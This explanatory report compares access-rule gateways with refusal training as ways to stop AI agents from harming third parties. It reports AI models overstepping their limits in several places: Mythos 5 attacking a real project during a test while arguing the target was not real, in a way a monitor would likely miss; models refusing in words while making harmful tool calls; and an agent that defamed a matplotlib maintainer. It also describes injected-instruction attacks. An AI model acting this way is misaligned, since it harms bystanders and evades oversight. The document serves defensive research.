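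In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often took the project's file of instructions for AI programming assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this sort, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They found none for the opposite conclusion, so they describe the model's behaviour as "motivated reasoning". Depending on the model, the models mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack.

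Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a company can't judge how an assistant will treat people by asking it or by testing whether it refuses a list of harmful requests.

### Newer models and Anthropic's assessment

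Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on six other models. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, did not attack in any of the runs. This may be partly because it recognised the test. Its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and models that notice this generally don't attack. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it identified the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The improvement in Opus 5.5 may well be real, but the researchers can't measure its size with a test that the model recognises.

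Anthropic's separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), records unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs, and notes that the hacking safeguards on the company's general-release models were off. Anthropic also replayed the attack from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This gap between models is much wider than the one AISI found, possibly because the two teams started their replays at different points and gave the models different information.

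In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said the failures underlying the model's behaviour in the hacking exercise were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents and reflected wider problems with how the model behaves in evaluations. The company also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

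An earlier incident gives some reason to doubt that such systems will always work. Mythos 5 had also acted against real targets in one of Anthropic's own tests. Järviniemi and colleagues, citing Anthropic's analysis, report that the monitor Anthropic used to review transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the behaviour, because it would have read the model's reasoning that the targets were not real.

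## Rules and refusal training compared

Two studies come close to testing access rules and trained refusals on the same requests. Klisura and colleagues compared three ways of making a language model follow database permissions, and Kodathala sent the same attacks to 15 models with and without a gateway. Both studies mainly test what a requester may do, so they give only indirect evidence about protecting a third person like Dana.

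### Three ways to enforce database permissions

Klisura and colleagues took two public collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles. One role could read everything, one could read only some tables, one could read only some columns of each table, and one could read very little. The right response to a question depended on the role. It was a working query if the role's permissions covered the data, and "Access Denied" if they did not. The researchers tried three set-ups:

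1. A single model reads the question and the permissions, then either writes the query or refuses.
2. One model writes the query without considering permissions, and another model, the verifier, checks the query against them.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model on permitted and forbidden questions, so that it learns to make the whole decision itself.

They scored the refusals with F1, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of refusals that were correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of forbidden questions that the system refused. A model that refused everything would have perfect recall but poor precision. F1 is low if either measure is low, and a perfect score is 1:

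F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

These are the scores without worked examples in the prompt:

| Set-up | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a verifier | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Mistral-7B with a verifier | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning worked best on Spider, which had supplied the training examples, but much less well on BIRD's unfamiliar databases. On BIRD, 44% of the fine-tuned model's refusals were mistakes (precision 0.562), and it let 19% of the forbidden questions through (recall 0.807). A company whose databases change often would probably do better with the verifier.

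How well a verifier works depends on the model behind it, though. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier for the scores in the table. When Mistral-7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries instead, the score on Spider was 0.671, lower than GPT-4o-mini's score alone. Even the stronger verifier can lower the score. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.832 alone and 0.775 with a verifier.

Longer policies lowered the scores of all three set-ups. The researchers grouped BIRD's permissions by length, with group averages ranging from about 2,700 to about 22,700 characters. From the shortest group to the longest, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini alone, from 0.90 to 0.69 with a verifier, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Some figures from this test contradict each other. With long policies, the verifier set-up reportedly refused 97.4% of forbidden questions but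 also wrongly permitted 33%. The general decline is therefore more believable than the exact split between leaks and needless refusals.

All four models in the study are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The bigger limitation is that a language model makes the decision in every set-up, so the study compares three kinds of soft enforcement. Hard enforcement appears only in the answer key, which ordinary software produced by comparing the tables and columns in each question's reference query with the role's permissions. A database can run the same check on any query a model writes, and a policy of 22,700 characters won't make the check less accurate.

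### Fifteen models and one gateway

Kodathala's experiment includes hard enforcement. He adapted eight attacks from *Agents of Chaos* and gave 15 models access to dangerous tools. He ran each attack five times with different amounts of randomness and counted a refusal only if the model avoided the dangerous tool call in all five runs.

| Attacks refused, out of eight | Models |
|---|---|
| 8 | Fable 5 |
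| 6 | Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiniMax M3, MiMo V2.5 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 4 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 |
| 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

The remaining model, Qwen3 Max, refused one of the four attacks it received before its provider limited access. Opus 4.8 was the most expensive model but refused only half the attacks, so price was a poor guide to safety. A content classifier, which looks for harmful text, flagged only four of the eight attacks. Most of the attacks were ordinary-sounding requests from people who had no right to make them.

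With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from the policy, which denied the necessary tools to everyone except the agent's owner. None of the attacks came from the owner. More usefully, the outcome no longer depended on the model, so a company could switch from Fable 5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro without weakening this protection.

The length of the text didn't affect the gateway either. In another test, Kodathala hid an instruction to leak data in the middle of a harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) long, but tried to leak the data at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. Five models made 12 attempts in total, and the gateway blocked them all.

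A gateway can also reduce usefulness more than it improves security. On 20 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking tests, no attack succeeded against Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash, even without a defence. Adding the gateway cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models, because its list of known payees blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. In the runs with the gateway, however, the models did make seven tool calls that served the attacker, including two password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven.

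Kodathala is the paper's only author, and he designed the gateway, wrote its policies and chose the tests. The samples are also tiny, since one blocked payment accounted for the whole 20-point drop. The wide spread between models is believable because Mittal found something similar with older models. But the gateway's perfect score is weak evidence of how well another company's rules would work, especially if outsiders had legitimate reasons to use the same tools.

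### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers do much of their refusal training on written answers, and it doesn't fully carry over to tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on similar harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Ordinary software checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health data. The models refused 44% to 76% of the requests in chat. With tools, they made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the requests each had refused in chat.

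The requests with tools asked for specific tools by name, so some of the gap between the two versions may come from wording. A safety reminder in the prompt helped some models much more than others. It reduced the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

A model can refuse and act in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the text. Klisura and colleagues saw the same problem in small models that wrote "Access Denied" and then the forbidden query. A salesman's assistant could say it can't contact Dana while sending her the email. Software outside the model could hold any call that arrives with a refusal, but someone has to think to add that check.

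Training a model on written refusals alone sometimes reduces its harmful tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, it lowered the rate of these calls in three models by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points. Other runs were inconclusive, so a developer can't count on the effect without testing for it.

Newer models do much better when a person explicitly forbids an action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 100 retail cases each. They ran each case twice, with the person approving the proposed action in one run and rejecting it in the other. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. With 100 cases per model, the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7% for each model. The test also didn't include attempts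 to trick the models.

The same study found failures in ordinary software when it tested public workflows for n8n, a program that connects applications and can pause for someone's approval. In 4 of 59 comparable workflows, the protected action went ahead after the person clicked "Reject". Three never checked which button was clicked, and the fourth went to the right branch but recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only that such a step existed would have passed them.

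Most requests come without an explicit rejection, so the agent has to judge the limits of its task. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of tasks, and giving them more time to reason did not consistently help.

### Seven cases

How well each approach protects people depends on the situation:

| Case | Access rule in a gateway | Refusal training |
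|---|---|---|
| A listed person | Blocks calls that contain the person's ID | Includes nothing about the ban |
| Someone added today | Applies once the gateway has the new list | Would take new training |
| An unlisted stranger | Helps only if the rule covers everyone or a type of action | Can help if the harm is recognisable |
| Harmful text with no tool call | Has no call to check | Often produces a refusal |
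| Permitted steps that add up to harm | Needs a rule about the combination | May help, but unreliably |
| Mistaken identity | Can verify the requester, but not whom the requester meant | May lead the model to ask, or it may guess |
| A legitimate exception | Works if somebody wrote it down | Lets the model weigh a reason but not verify it |

For Dana, who is on the list, the gateway is clearly better. It compares each recipient with `u-4821`, and this works just as reliably if the list has a thousand other names. A company could put the list in the prompt instead, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that a recent model would usually obey it. But those models had to remember one rejection of one specific action. A ban on contacting Dana has to work for every tool and phrasing, and scores dropped with longer policies, which suggests that a long list would make this harder.

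If a case officer adds another employee to the list at noon, a gateway can apply the ban to the next call. The updated list also has to reach anything that relies on older information. Baracaldo gives the example of ShieldAgent, a guard system that compares a new plan with similar ones previously labelled as safe. A plan that was safe last month may be unsafe now, for instance because the employee who made the request has left the company.

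Access rules don't block the salesman's request for a hostile post about Dana, because the reply involves no tool call. The model may refuse, and a guard model that reads replies could also catch the post. Neither is certain to work, since even the better models tested by Gupta and colleagues answered about a quarter of the harmful requests in plain chat.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

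Refusal training is supposed to protect people who are not on any list, but it did not protect Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a person to take part in every contribution and understand it.

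According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. Willison (2026) noted on his blog on February 12 that the agent also linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code. The agent later apologised.

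The agent ran on OpenClaw. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

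The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. Other instructions, in coarser words, were not to be unpleasant and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's refusal training.

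Nobody can be certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh cites activity data as evidence of autonomy, since the post appeared 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous work. But the operator's account can't be verified, and the operator could have sent instructions at any time.

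If the agent did act alone, it never received a harmful request to refuse. It was given the task of fixing scientific software and came up with the idea of attacking a maintainer while doing that. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model's training failed. Shambaugh points out that safeguards at the large AI companies don't help with open models that people run on their own computers, where an owner can also remove the refusal training.

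A list of protected people would not have helped Shambaugh either. The operator had no reason to list him, and the agent came across him only when he rejected its code. A list of permitted people could have protected the strangers in the AI Security Institute's test, but MJ Rathbun's job was to find projects and deal with their maintainers, so it had to be able to contact people the operator didn't know.

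A rule about the type of action, such as holding every public post until a person had read it, could have worked. But it would have been awkward to enforce, because the agent used the same GitHub tool for its blog, comments and code, so a gateway would have had to check which project each call affected. The operator would also have had to want such a rule, and had told the agent to publish a blog specifically to avoid receiving messages from it. An operator who doesn't care about strangers is unlikely to write rules to protect them.

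Refusal training may still protect strangers more often than this case suggests. Kodathala recreated the false accusation that the agent Ash had emailed to its contacts, and tried it on six models. Only one attempted to send it. The sample is small, but the other five did not try to send the accusation even though no rule protected the man in the story.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose Dana's calendar is off limits, but the salesman may look up who works on each project and which rooms each project has booked. He asks the assistant for both and learns that Dana's team will be in room 214 at ten on Thursday. Each lookup is harmless by itself, and neither mentions u-4821.

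Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes rules about combinations of actions. The system sorts tool calls into types, such as reading confidential data or sending something outside the company, and keeps a record of the types an agent has already used in a session. An administrator writes a set *X* of forbidden pairs. If the agent has already performed an action of type *t*ᵢ, the system blocks any action of type *t*ⱼ for which

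{*t*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ} ∈ *X*.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if, for each such outcome, *X* contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The proof is short, because the rules always block whichever action in the pair comes second. Making *X* complete is the hard part. The rules stopped all 544 simulated attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed a single pair from *X*, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded.

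An attacker can also avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step. For example, an agent could read a secret document, copy its contents into a new file and send that file to a colleague. To stop this, Muruaga's system accepts rules about longer sequences. But it keeps no record after a session ends, so the salesman could ask about the project today and the rooms tomorrow.

These rules also interfere with ordinary work. In tests on 949 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, the rules reduced the share of completed user tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved some of the blocked actions. In Dana's case, the company would have to forbid combining project lists with room bookings, even though many employees do this every week to arrange meetings.

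A model has an advantage here because it reads the whole conversation. It might notice that the salesman keeps asking where one woman will be, whereas somebody would have to foresee each route to write a rule against it. Muruaga's tests can't show how often a model would notice, because they measure the rules alone by assuming that the model obeys the attacker. If the salesman spreads his questions over several conversations, the model may have as little information as the gateway.

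### Mistaken identity and legitimate exceptions

An assistant can be wrong about who is asking or about whom the request affects. Software can largely solve the first problem. In Kodathala's system, each user has a secret key, and the user's software combines it with the message, the time and a random number to produce a signature. The gateway checks the signature and accepts each random number only once, so nobody can copy an old message and resend it. A stranger who changes a display name to the owner's still lacks the owner's key.

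In nine cases based on *Agents of Chaos*, the full system blocked every attack, while a version that checked only the arguments of tool calls blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool in a way that would have been fine for the owner. Kodathala built the weaker version himself to imitate a rival design, so the comparison shows what checking identity adds rather than which product is better.

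A signature can't show which Dana the salesman meant, and the gateway won't stop the model from picking the Dana in the warehouse. A careful model might notice that the draft concerns a sales project and ask him which Dana he means. This is one of the few cases where a model's judgement can correct a mistake that an exact rule can't detect.

Legitimate exceptions depend on reliable information about the requester. When a personnel case officer asks the assistant to email Dana, a gateway can confirm the officer's role from the login. A model that relies on the conversation has only the officer's claim, and the salesman can type the same words. If the model accepts such claims, the ban is easy to get around, but if it rejects them, the officer can't do her job.

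Rules handle unforeseen exceptions badly, as the blocked payment in Kodathala's test shows, and NOMOS made the same kind of mistake with new payees. Asking a person for approval helps only if the software acts on the answer. Deng and colleagues found that CrewAI, a program for running agents, lost approved actions after certain pauses. It carried out none of the 672 rejected actions but failed to carry out 336 of the 672 approved ones. Such a failure could be as serious as a security breach if the approved action is a warning about a gas leak.

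### The best case for each

The best argument for access rules is that people can check them before anything happens. An administrator can read the ban on contacting u-4821, test it and get the same result whichever model the company uses. Refusal training doesn't offer that certainty, and if Dana's safety depends on the ban, a company should not have to rely on the model happening to refuse.

Defenders of refusal training can reply that this certainty covers only what somebody thought to write down. Most people who could be harmed aren't on any list, and an agent's operator may have no interest in protecting them. A developer can train a model once and give some protection to everybody its users might encounter. The n8n workflows also show that a rule can look correct to a reader and still fail in practice.

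They can add that models are improving. Fable 5 refused all eight of Kodathala's attacks, and the newer models in the study by Deng and colleagues obeyed every rejection. If this continues, separate rules might seem like a burdensome precaution against mistakes that models no longer make. FORGE, too, stopped most attacks but also prevented many ordinary tasks from being completed.

However, even a better-behaved model would need a list of the people the company has decided to protect. Somebody would have to supply the list, keep it current and verify who is asking, which would again be an access rule. Whether the model or a gateway applied the rule would depend on how often the model made mistakes and how much harm one mistake could do.

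The disagreement therefore depends largely on where the reason for refusing can be found. A trained model can recognise a threat in the request itself, but it needs a rule if the reason is in a personnel file.

### Using both layers

Baracaldo counts a trained model as one layer of defence and recommends adding others. The chance that a harmful action gets past both a model and a gateway is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(gateway fails | model fails).

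The last term is the chance that the gateway fails when the model has already failed. If a model carries out half of all attacks and the gateway misses a tenth of those, one attack in twenty succeeds. A gateway is most useful if it catches what the model misses. Kodathala's attacks are a good example, because many sounded harmless but came from people without permission. A guard model trained on data similar to the assistant's might miss the same requests, so it could add much less protection than its own test scores suggest.

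The layers also have to work together. An assistant that is blocked may treat this as a technical fault and look for another route, as agents did in the study by Jha and colleagues. Baracaldo suggests that developers agree on standard error codes, like the web's "404" for a missing page. A code that means "forbidden" could signal the assistant to stop without revealing whom the rule protects. A model that obeys this signal would make the gateway safer, and the gateway would still block the original call if the model ignored it.

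Each layer also blocks some legitimate requests by mistake. If a model and a gateway each allow 95% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 90% get through both. A company can reduce these mistakes by having only the gateway check for listed people and only the model check for threatening language.

Access rules and refusal training both fail when the request sounds harmless and the person isn't on the list. The day before Dana reports her colleague, he can ask the assistant to find a slot in her calendar and send her a message. The gateway has no company ban to enforce, and nothing in the request gives the model a reason to refuse. Dana's sister, who works elsewhere, may never be on the list.

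Limits that apply to everyone, such as hiding where colleagues will be or capping messages to any one person, can narrow this gap because they work even if nobody knows that Dana is at risk. But she would still receive the first message, because a company that lets its staff email one another can't treat every email as a threat.
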